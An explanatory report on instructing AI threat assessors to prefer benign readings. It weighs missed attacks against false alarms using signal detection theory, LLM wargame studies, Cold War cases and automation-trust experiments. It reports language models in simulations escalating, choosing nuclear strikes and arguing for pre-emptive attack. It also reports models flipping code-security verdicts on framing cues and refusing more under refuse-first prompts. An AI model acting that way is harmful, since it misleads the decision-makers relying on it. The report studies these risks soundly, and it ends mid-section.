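# Missed attacks and exploitability when AI threat assessors are steered toward benign readings

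## What it means to steer a threat assessor toward benign readings

A threat assessor is a person, an office or an AI system that judges from evidence whether an attack is coming. For most of the last century, intelligence staffs did this work. Defence ministries now also try out large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for planning and analysis. Whoever operates such a model can give it standing instructions, such as to prefer innocent explanations of what a rival state does. This instruction is meant to reduce false alarms, but it could do harm when the rival does mean to attack.

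Suppose a state announces an autumn exercise near its border with a neighbour and moves four armoured divisions into the area. Satellite images show tanks, fuel depots, a field hospital and bridging equipment. The state held a smaller exercise there last year, and the two governments are in dispute over a river port. On the benign reading, the state is training as announced, since armies practise crossing rivers and treating wounded, and they need fuel and hospitals to do it. Or it wants to frighten its neighbour over the port and will then send the troops home. On the hostile reading, the exercise is cover for an attack. The announcement explains in advance everything the satellites will detect, and the divisions can cross the border from their training positions. Every item in the images fits both readings, so the assessment depends heavily on which one the assessor considers first.

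A benign reading is an interpretation of ambiguous activity as defensive, routine or bluff. A benign-reading policy is a standing instruction or habit of preferring such readings until the evidence against them is strong. A human staff can have such a policy without anyone having written it down, and a model may have picked one up in training. The assessor can make two kinds of error, a false alarm (a warning when no attack is coming) and a miss (no warning when one is). These errors can be hard to count because if the neighbour mobilises on a correct warning and the rival then drops its planned attack, the warning will probably be recorded as a false alarm.

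### Belief, warning and response

The assessor in this case estimates what the rival intends, decides whether that estimate justifies a warning, and recommends a response. Suppose it puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent, and the office's rule is to warn at 10 per cent or higher. It issues a warning and advises the government to call up reservists. An operator who wants calmer output can intervene at any of these three steps, with different results for the people who read the report.

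If the instruction lowers the assessor's estimate from 20 per cent to 8, the assessor sends no warning and nobody further along learns of the original estimate. If it raises the threshold for warning to 30 per cent, there is still no warning, but the 20 per cent estimate stays in the written assessment, and a minister less willing to accept risk can still act on it. If the instruction changes only the recommended response, the warning goes out as before, perhaps with advice to telephone the rival's general staff before calling up any troops.

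Much of the experimental evidence on language models concerns the responses they recommend, while the fear of missed attacks concerns whether they judge an attack likely and warn of it. A model may recommend restraint because it judges an attack unlikely, or because it judges an attack likely but expects mobilising to make matters worse. The recommendation alone does not show which. A model could also influence decisions through its assessments and warnings without any formal authority. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that models may still shape the assessments those humans receive.

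### Why anyone would prefer the benign reading

The theoretical case for steering comes from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often leave other states less safe. In the constructed case, the neighbour calls up reservists as a precaution. The rival, which may have wanted only an exercise, now faces a mobilised army and has a reason to keep its divisions where they are. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known treatment. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises him, the dilemma explains how states with compatible goals and no authority above them can still end up in competition and at war.

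Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, also asked when the dilemma eases, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual betrayal. Cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual conflict does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over offence, and if defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Tanks and bridging equipment are hard to classify this way. A benign-reading policy mainly affects one of these conditions, the expectation of cooperation. It does nothing to reduce the harm of being exploited, which may be very great for a state facing four armoured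 divisions on its border.

Jervis contrasted two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, usually illustrated by the First World War, states exaggerate each other's hostility. Each makes threats that it expects will make the other back down, but the threats confirm what the other feared. In the deterrence model, usually illustrated by the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions or inaction persuade it that it can go further. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the two models. Both trace war to policies that a state wrongly expects to bring the other side into line, but the misperceptions are opposite.

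Formal work gives the spiral some support. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) builds on a model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky in which two groups meet repeatedly, some members may be "bad" types, and each side has only a noisy private view of the other's past actions. These conditions are enough to produce self-fulfilling cycles of distrust, which suggests that one misread exercise could do damage for years. But the model also includes uncertainty about bad types, and a presumption of innocence is wrong against a truly hostile state.

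The two models imply opposite responses to the border exercise. If the rival wants only security, the benign-reading policy spares both sides a dangerous mobilisation. If it wants the port and is testing whether anyone will resist, the same policy lets the attack through and may encourage it. Which model applies depends on what the rival wants, which is what the assessor has to determine. An operator who builds the policy into an AI assessor has partly answered that question before any evidence comes in. This could still be sensible, for instance with a rival whose exercises have ended peacefully many times, but the operator should recognise it as a judgement about that rival.

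The two models also overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe spirals that start in contempt, when one state thinks another is cowardly and bullies it, expecting no firm response. Appeasement can produce that contempt. A neighbour that does not respond to several threatening exercises may therefore bring on the kind of conflict it hoped to avoid. In a later article on war and misperception, written with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, Jervis described two errors that leaders could make. They could see dangerous policies as safe or, late in a conflict, see war as inevitable and strike first to limit the destruction. A policy of favouring benign readings raises the risk of the first error and offers some protection against the second.

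### The 2024 simulations and later work

A newer motive for steering comes from experiments in which language models were quick to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which a single model controlled eight invented nations with short histories and goals that sometimes conflicted. Over 14 simulated days, each nation could send unlimited messages and take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored actions by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. They ran five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and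 a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training, and its average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In that scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose them in about 7 per cent of its actions. Every model also built up its armed forces in every scenario, although disarmament was an available action. In one run GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple by citing the threat from Purple's newly acquired nuclear weapons, which is close to the mechanism the spiral model describes.

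These results are dated because the models are several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues warned that details of the prompts probably affected the behaviour. The prompts gave some nations the goal of changing the world order. Rivera and colleagues also guessed, but did not test, that the models had absorbed a bias from scholarly literature that focuses more on how states escalate than on how they de-escalate. More important for the present question, the escalation score measures responses. Nobody scored whether Red had judged Purple's intentions correctly, so the study contains no count of false alarms.

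Later studies have mostly confirmed the tendency but suggest it is less uniform. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers changed significantly with the scenario.

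Jensen and colleagues gave 76 escalation scenarios to eight newer models, varying which state the model advised and running every prompt five times. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. When the prompt also said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear choices rose significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. This wording pushes toward alarm and an operator's calming instruction would push the other way, but the uneven effect is a reason to doubt that one instruction will move every model alike. The scenarios have no correct answers, so this benchmark cannot be used to count misses or false alarms either.

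Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, also tested the security dilemma experimentally. Pairs of agents, each pair running on one of four models, chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. In the baseline version, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round, before either agent had seen the other act. The share fell to 42.5 per cent when the agents could exchange public messages and rose to 81.3 per cent with three agents. In their private explanations, agents sometimes argued for striking first as a precaution. However, the game used Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, under which attacking scores higher in any single round whatever the other side intends, so an agent could attack without having misread the other side.

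*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises, three geopolitical and one about a wildfire. The models explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about adversaries. Yet in the exercises with two rounds, the models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students escalated too. If a model can escalate while reasoning in cooperative terms, its escalation need not come from hostile readings, and steering it toward benign readings may change its recommendations little. The evidence is indirect, because another model labelled the explanations and a stated rationale may not be what drove the choice.

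### What the instructions look like

An operator could put a benign-reading policy into a few lines of text. These examples are constructed:

- "Before you consider any hostile explanation, list the defensive and routine explanations for the activity."
- "Describe the situation as the rival's leaders see it, including what they may fear from us."
- "Do not infer hostile intent unless several independent pieces of strong evidence support it."

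The instruction to list explanations influences belief through the order in which the assessor considers them. For the border exercise, it would put training, routine and bluff before the possibility that the exercise is cover for an attack. A careful analyst might use the same order to avoid jumping to conclusions, and it does no harm if the hostile explanation is then considered just as seriously. Taking the rival's view doesn't necessarily make an assessment more benign, because the rival's leaders may look across the border and see a weak garrison and a port worth having as well as a threat. The constructed wording leans toward the benign reading because it mentions only what the rival fears.

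The demand for strong evidence is the most direct of the three, and small changes in its wording change what it affects. "Do not infer hostile intent" targets the assessor's belief. "Do not issue a warning" would affect the warning but not the stated probability. An operator who wanted to change only the recommended response could instead write "Recommend no measure that the rival could mistake for preparation to attack." The prompts that Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* are closest to this last type, since the most effective of them asked a model to think about de-escalation before it acted.

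Such instructions can have an effect in combination that none has alone. The assessor described earlier puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent and warns at 10. If one instruction lowers its estimate to 12 per cent, it still warns. It also still warns if another instruction leaves the estimate at 20 but raises the warning threshold to 15. With both in place, the estimate of 12 is below the threshold of 15, so the assessor does not warn. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general, and an operator who tested each instruction separately would not find it.

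Anyone considering a benign-reading policy therefore has to ask how many real attacks the assessor would fail to warn of. That number depends on whether the instruction helps the assessor tell exercises from attacks or only makes it slower to warn of either. Researchers have run few direct tests of language models on military warning, so most of the evidence comes from crisis simulations, cyber-defence and the record of human warning offices.

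The effect of the instruction also depends on whether the rival knows about it. If the rival doesn't know, it prepares its attack as it would have anyway, and the assessor misses some share of such attacks. A rival that has learned of the instruction can choose preparations that are easy to read as benign, starting by announcing an exercise. In the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) also found that predictable restraint could be exploited, as rivals learned that they could safely escalate against one habitually restrained model.

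## The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks

Signal detection theory provides a way to estimate how many more attacks an assessor would miss when a benign-reading policy makes it less likely to warn. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century to describe radar operators and people listening for faint sounds. Researchers now also apply it to language models.

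### Two curves and a threshold

The theory reduces everything the assessor knows about a crisis to one number, the strength of the evidence for an attack. In the border exercise, the tanks and bridging equipment would raise that number and the advance announcement would lower it. Most harmless crises produce weak evidence and a few look alarming, so plotting how often each strength occurs gives a bell-shaped curve. Real attacks form a second curve, higher on the scale because they usually leave more traces. The two curves overlap because a large exercise can look more like an attack than a well-hidden invasion does.

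The assessor warns when the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of the attack curve above the threshold, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the harmless curve above the same threshold.

Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Nobody observes the curves directly, but anyone who has counted hits and false alarms can work back to them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which assume two normal curves of equal width:

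d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.77) is about 0.75 and z(0.23) is about −0.75. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two peaks. It is zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, positive when the assessor is biased against warning and negative when it is biased toward warning.

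An accuracy score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. Dong and colleagues compared two small language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of when to call an outside tool. The models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a measure that gives equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it. Two warning offices could likewise have similar scores even though one misses attacks and the other constantly raises false alarms.

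Plotting H against F as the threshold moves along the scale gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. For an assessor with no discernment, the curve is a straight diagonal because H and F are always equal. The more discerning the assessor, the more the curve bows toward the corner where H is 1 and F is 0. An instruction that only makes the assessor warn less often moves it down its existing curve, so hits fall along with false alarms. An instruction that improves discernment moves the assessor to a higher curve, where false alarms can fall without losing hits. An operator who counts only false alarms can't tell these two changes apart.

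### A worked example

For example, an assessor with a d′ of 1.5 might have a threshold of 0.75, measured from the peak of the harmless curve. This is midway between the peaks, so the assessor warns in 23 per cent of harmless crises and misses 23 per cent of attacks. If a benign-reading instruction raises the threshold to 1.5 without changing discernment, false alarms fall to 7 per cent. But the threshold is now at the peak of the attack curve, so the assessor misses half of all attacks.

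Attacks are rare, so these percentages give a poor idea of the numbers involved. The table assumes 1,000 crises, 10 of which end in attack. Its last row adds a more discerning assessor for comparison.

| Assessor | False alarms | Missed attacks | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, threshold 0.75 | 224 | 2.3 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| d′ = 1.5, threshold 1.5 | 66 | 5.0 | 7.0% | 0.5% |
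| d′ = 2.25, threshold 1.5 | 66 | 2.3 | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The instruction prevents about 158 false alarms but adds 2.7 missed attacks. These effects balance out if a missed attack is about 58 times as harmful as a false alarm. The more discerning assessor prevents as many false alarms with no extra misses, though its operator could instead have used the improvement to catch more attacks.

The instruction also makes the absence of a warning weaker evidence of safety. The chance of an attack when the assessor has given no warning rises from about 0.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Either figure alone would reassure a minister, but the second is nearly twice the first. Warnings become more credible, since about one in 14 precedes an attack, up from one in 30.

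Measuring only the share of crises the assessor judges correctly would make the instruction look like a clear success, because that share rises from 77 to 93 per cent. The measure is misleading, since an assessor that never warned would score 99 per cent. Staff would also be slow to notice the harm from experience. An office that handles 20 crises a year would see about three fewer false alarms every year, but an additional missed attack only about once in 18 years.

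These figures are illustrative, and the base rate and d′ of a real warning office would be very hard to measure. The calculation also assumes both curves stay fixed, but an attacker can move the attack curve toward the harmless one by masking its preparations.

### Where the threshold should stand

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose that, on the evidence in hand, the probability of attack is p. If the assessor warns, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and the state pays the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p and the state pays the cost of a miss. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

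p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The office described earlier, which warns at a probability of 10 per cent, acts as if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If an instruction raises that threshold to 30 per cent, the office acts as if a miss is only 2.3 times as harmful. The operator may have wanted only calmer reports, but the change has the same effect as greatly lowering the estimated harm of a surprise attack.

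Bayes's rule converts this condition into a threshold on the evidence. The odds of attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often attacks produce evidence of this strength than harmless crises do. The best threshold is the point where

likelihood ratio = odds against attack × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

In the example, the odds against attack are 99 to 1. For normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at evidence strength x is e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). The ratio is 1 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 3.1 at 1.5. Dividing 99 by 3.1 gives 32, so a threshold of 1.5 is best when a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.75 is best when a miss is 99 times as bad.

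The earlier figure of 58 comes from comparing only those two thresholds. If a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm, the two thresholds do the same total harm, but a threshold of about 1.1 would do less than either. An operator might therefore be right to want fewer false alarms and still raise the threshold too far.

The base rate matters as much as the costs do. If relations worsen until 50 crises in 1,000 end in attack, and a miss still costs 32 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.4. An instruction written when attacks were rarer would then be badly wrong, and the operator could not tell this from its wording.

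Many people would consider a surprise attack far more than 32 or 58 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1,000 times, the formula gives a threshold so low that the assessor would warn in 79 per cent of harmless crises. No government could mobilise that often. If one tried, its neighbours would respond to each mobilisation, and its own officials would start ignoring the warnings. A realistic estimate has to include these effects in the harm of a false alarm.

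The most serious danger of a false alarm is that it may start a war. Suppose that one false alarm in 30 led to a war as destructive as the surprise attack. A miss would then be, on average, at most 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a threshold of 1.5 would be about right or even slightly low. If only one false alarm in 10,000 led to such a war, the risk of accidental war would hardly limit how much worse a miss could be than a false alarm. The case for a benign-reading policy depends heavily on which of these rates is closer to the truth.

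The harm from a missed attack should be measured as the difference between being attacked with a warning and being attacked without one. That difference is small if the government would ignore the warning or has too little time to act on it. A high threshold for issuing a warning can itself leave too little time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) criticises American military plans that assume an unmistakable warning before war begins. Copple once watched planners argue for more than 90 minutes without agreeing on what would count as such a warning.

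Copple's historical cases include Pearl Harbor. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941 and also knew that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. About an hour before the attack, radar on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft. The duty officer took them for American bombers flying in from the mainland and told the radar operators to disregard them. Copple thinks the commanders in Hawaii had enough to act on but waited for something clearer.

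This fairly describes a threshold set too high, but the case alone doesn't show how much lower it should have been. Pearl Harbor is famous because the attack came, and choosing a better threshold would also require knowing how often similar signs had appeared in weeks when nothing followed. Historians rarely collect that record. Copple's more recent case is more useful to a warning office because the signs came in stages. American and British services warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead, on evidence that did not persuade Germany or France, and field hospitals appeared near the border only in the last days. A state that waited for the hospitals would have lost most of its time to prepare.

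### RYAN and Able Archer 83

The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the best-known case of assessors steered the other way, toward hostile readings. In 1981 its intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer's CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* describes the accompanying collection programme, known by its Russian acronym, RYAN. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". An officer who took this literally would set a very low threshold for raising an alarm.

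The indicators were prone to false alarms. Miles lists many of them in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drawing on Eastern European archives. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these have common innocent causes. The final list had 292 items. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week for harmless reasons, independently of the rest, the programme would have produced about three false signs a week, and only one week in 20 would have had none.

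In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual command-post exercise that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet officers had reason to distrust exercises, because the Soviet Union had used one as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later described urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November. He took them to mean that the KGB feared the countdown to a real first strike might have begun.

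How close this came to war is still in dispute. For *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The Board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert during the exercise. It believed that Soviet leaders genuinely thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that had fought for the report's release, presented it as proof that the scare was real when it became public. Kaplan (2021) read a further release of documents as evidence that the two sides had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

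Miles disagrees, arguing mainly that RYAN was not yet a working system. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and a month before the exercise the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. The list of indicators was not final until 1986. The claim of a near miss rests largely on Gordievsky's recollections. In the Warsaw Pact documents he examined, Miles found no sign that leaders considered a pre-emptive strike or took the exercise for a disguised attack. Memoirs by senior Soviet figures do not mention the exercise. Miles kept to his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, a 2021 article published after the release that persuaded Kaplan.

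Miles has the better evidence about what leaders thought, since the Board worked mainly from Western sources. But the KGB's own archives remain closed, and the 2021 release contained intelligence suggesting that the commander of a Soviet air army had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Units can go on alert without anyone in the Kremlin expecting an attack, and an accident during the alert could still have been dangerous. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the Soviet Union was about to strike first, nor can anyone use it to reliably estimate the risk that the exercise created, which is needed for calculating the trade-off.

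American analysts made the opposite judgement. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war, and dismissed the leaders' statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board objected that the analysts had explained away inconvenient facts to defend a single strong conclusion. It wanted them to give each interpretation two weights, one for its probability and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. This is close to a verbal version of the threshold formula. By this reasoning, the analysts could have been right that bluster was the most likely explanation, as Miles's evidence suggests, but still wrong to give the President so little sense of the alternative.

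On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the report an error. The Conversation describes this episode alongside the Able Archer exercise, during which the American general Leonard Perroots saw the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the readiness of his own forces. Petrov rejected the hostile reading itself, while Perroots, according to Miles, feared the worst and held back only his response. People often overlook this difference. A policy that steers an assessor's beliefs toward benign readings would imitate Petrov, whose judgment would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real. Perroots's restraint left his superiors free to act on the warning.

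Whatever the truth about Able Archer, wrongly assuming hostile intent did lead to deaths in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet interceptor shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence said privately that the authorities had been convinced it was a spy plane. This was not strictly a false alarm, because they had not mistaken the plane for an attack, but an assessor more willing to consider an innocent explanation might have prevented the deaths.

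### When people stop trusting alarms

False alarms also affect how people treat the next warning. Israel, for example, went on alert in the spring of 1973, but no attack came until a few months later. There are too few such historical cases to isolate the effect, but psychologists have studied it in the laboratory with simple automated aids.

Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. In a 2004 analysis, the engineer Joachim Meyer argued that a rational user would treat these separately, basing compliance on how often alarms turn out to be true and reliance on how often silence turns out to be safe.

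Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials that counted, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group worked without help and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right 60 per cent of the time. One alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

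The alarm that often sounded falsely did more harm. Students who used it detected failures with a d′ of 2.04, against 2.61 with the alarm that missed most failures and 3.03 with no alarm. When it sounded correctly, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for the group whose alarm never sounded falsely. Even while their alarm was silent, which reliably meant there was no failure, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm. False alarms had therefore damaged reliance as well as compliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen hints of this earlier in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, when they tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones. Frequent false alarms drew their attention away from their other tasks and toward the raw data.

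This supports a benign-reading policy up to a point, since a threat assessor that warns constantly may leave its readers worse off than if they had none. But the silent alarm did little damage in the experiment because the students knew it was unreliable and could check the gauge themselves. When it missed a failure, they went along with its silence only 5 per cent of the time. A minister who reads an AI system's summary may not know that the system has been told to prefer innocent explanations, and usually can't inspect the satellite images. The students also faced a failure in every second trial and learned the right answer after each one, whereas a defence ministry might wait decades for a real attack.

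In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler studied aids that both raised false alarms and missed threats. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Before each search, the aid showed a red light if it had detected a "threat" and a green light if it had not. In one pair of groups, the green light was right 90 per cent of the time for both, but the red light was right 75 per cent of the time for one group and 95 per cent for the other. A rational user would have trusted the green light equally in both groups. Yet the students with the less reliable red light did not rely on the green one at all, while the other group did. Changing the reliability of the green light made no significant difference to how students treated the red one.

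If readers of threat assessments behave the same way, a benign-reading policy could mislead them. In the worked example, the higher threshold makes warnings about twice as likely to be true, which should encourage people to trust the assessor. Wiczorek and colleagues' results suggest that people may then also trust it more when it gives no warning, even though the chance of attack in those cases has nearly doubled. This inference is uncertain because the experiment used blurred digits rather than military warnings. It also did not isolate a change of threshold, since the aid with the more reliable red light had better discernment overall. Even the less reliable red light was right three times in four, whereas at most one warning in 14 is true in the worked example unless discernment improves.

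## Whether instructions make a language model more discerning or only less ready to warn

Elbaum and Panter showed that a short instruction can make a model escalate much less, but their experiment could not determine whether the model had become more discerning or only less ready to warn. They reran the 2024 wargame of Rivera and colleagues from its neutral starting scenario and used the same escalation scale. Mistral-7B, a small model, played all eight nations, and they ran each version of the game ten times.

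Three versions added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The context prompt summarised research on escalation, including the point that adversaries may see offensive forces as a threat. The planning prompt asked for private thoughts on how to pursue the nation's objectives without provoking unwanted reactions, and the de-escalation prompt asked for private thoughts on de-escalation strategies. Two more versions kept the original prompt but lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

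| Version | Mean escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Context prompt | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | −28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | −57% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

Under the de-escalation prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent and there were no nuclear strikes. The nations still escalated as the game went on, but their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the original prompt.

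As in the original wargame, the scores measure only what the nations did. A nation that stayed passive would score zero whether it had correctly judged its neighbour harmless or its neighbour was preparing to invade. Elbaum and Panter did not score whether the agents recognised an attack, and they acknowledge that their set-up cannot measure how well a nation achieved any objective besides controlling escalation. All eight nations also had the same calming instruction, so none faced a rival without it.

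The temperature results are another reason not to treat the scores as judgements of intent. Lowering the temperature gives a model no information about its rivals, yet it reduced escalation almost as much as the best prompt did. Each of the most severe actions adds 28 or 60 points to the score, and these may have been unlikely choices that a less random model rarely makes. The context prompt came closest to an instruction to consider how a rival sees the situation, and it had the smallest effect. The prompts and the lower temperature probably affected mainly the agents' choice of action, although nobody asked the agents what they thought their rivals intended.

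### Refusing unsafe requests

To separate discernment from the threshold, an experimenter needs cases with known answers and a count of both kinds of error. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had both in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, but they studied a different decision, whether to refuse a user's request. In their analysis, an unsafe request corresponds to an attack and a refusal to a warning.

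Researchers wrote eight families of system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. One family put answering first, another put refusing first, and the others stressed clarification, evidence or safe alternatives. Each family ranged from vague priorities to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. Each version had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, responded to the same 850 requests under every prompt.

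The prompts mainly moved the threshold. Effects are measured here by partial η² ("eta squared"), the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain. The choice of prompt family had a partial η² of .286 on the threshold and .080 on discernment. The choice of model had one of .914 on discernment, so an operator who wants a more discerning assessor has much more to gain from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt. All 13 models in the study refused more readily under the refuse-first prompts than under the answer-first ones. More precise instructions also made models readier to refuse, with no significant effect on discernment.

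The criterion averaged .302 under refuse-first prompts and .553 under answer-first prompts. If the curves are normal and equally wide, and d′ is at the study's average of about 2.37, this shift would lower wrongful refusals from 7 to 4 per cent and raise the share of unsafe requests that get past the model from 19 to 26 per cent.

Discernment varied a little between prompt families. It was highest under the answer-first prompts (d′ = 2.46) and significantly lower under prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supported it (d′ = 2.25). A benign-reading policy similarly demands strong evidence, so it might also reduce discernment somewhat. But most differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied between models. The scoring may also have contributed to the differences, because it counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse even when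 the question was a careful response to an unsafe request.

The results for the strongest models are tentative. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe, so a different answer to one of those eight would change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The ten fully tested models alone support the main finding, with effects of .360 on the threshold and .063 on discernment. However, a small language model labelled the responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with only 69 per cent of the final labels.

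### Looking for flaws in code

Reviewing software for security flaws is closer to a warning officer's work, because the reviewer looks for hidden danger in material that is usually harmless. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same pieces of code with different surrounding text. In the reassuring versions, a principal security engineer had written the code, the task was to verify that it met security standards, or an earlier check had found it safe. In the alarming versions, a junior developer had written the code, the task was to identify threats, or the earlier check had found a flaw.

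These cues influenced all eight models. On average, the framing of the task shifted verdicts by 33.2 per cent, the earlier verdict by 23.5 per cent and the author by 18.4 per cent. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly equal amounts, as a change of threshold would produce. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw. A military assessor might likewise warn because its instructions sound alarming, and then cite the wrong evidence.

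In the code tests, precision, the share of flagged code that really was vulnerable, stayed nearly flat, whereas the higher threshold in the worked example made warnings more credible. If the same happened in a warning office, a benign-reading policy would give officials fewer warnings but no more reason to believe them. Some models also responded to the author or the earlier verdict in the opposite direction from the one expected, so an operator can't assume that reassuring text will make every model warn less.

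### Moving the threshold from inside

An operator with access to a model's internals can change its threshold without giving it instructions. Dong and colleagues tested this with 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule determines the right answer and how strongly the situation favours using the tool, so researchers can estimate threshold and discernment separately.

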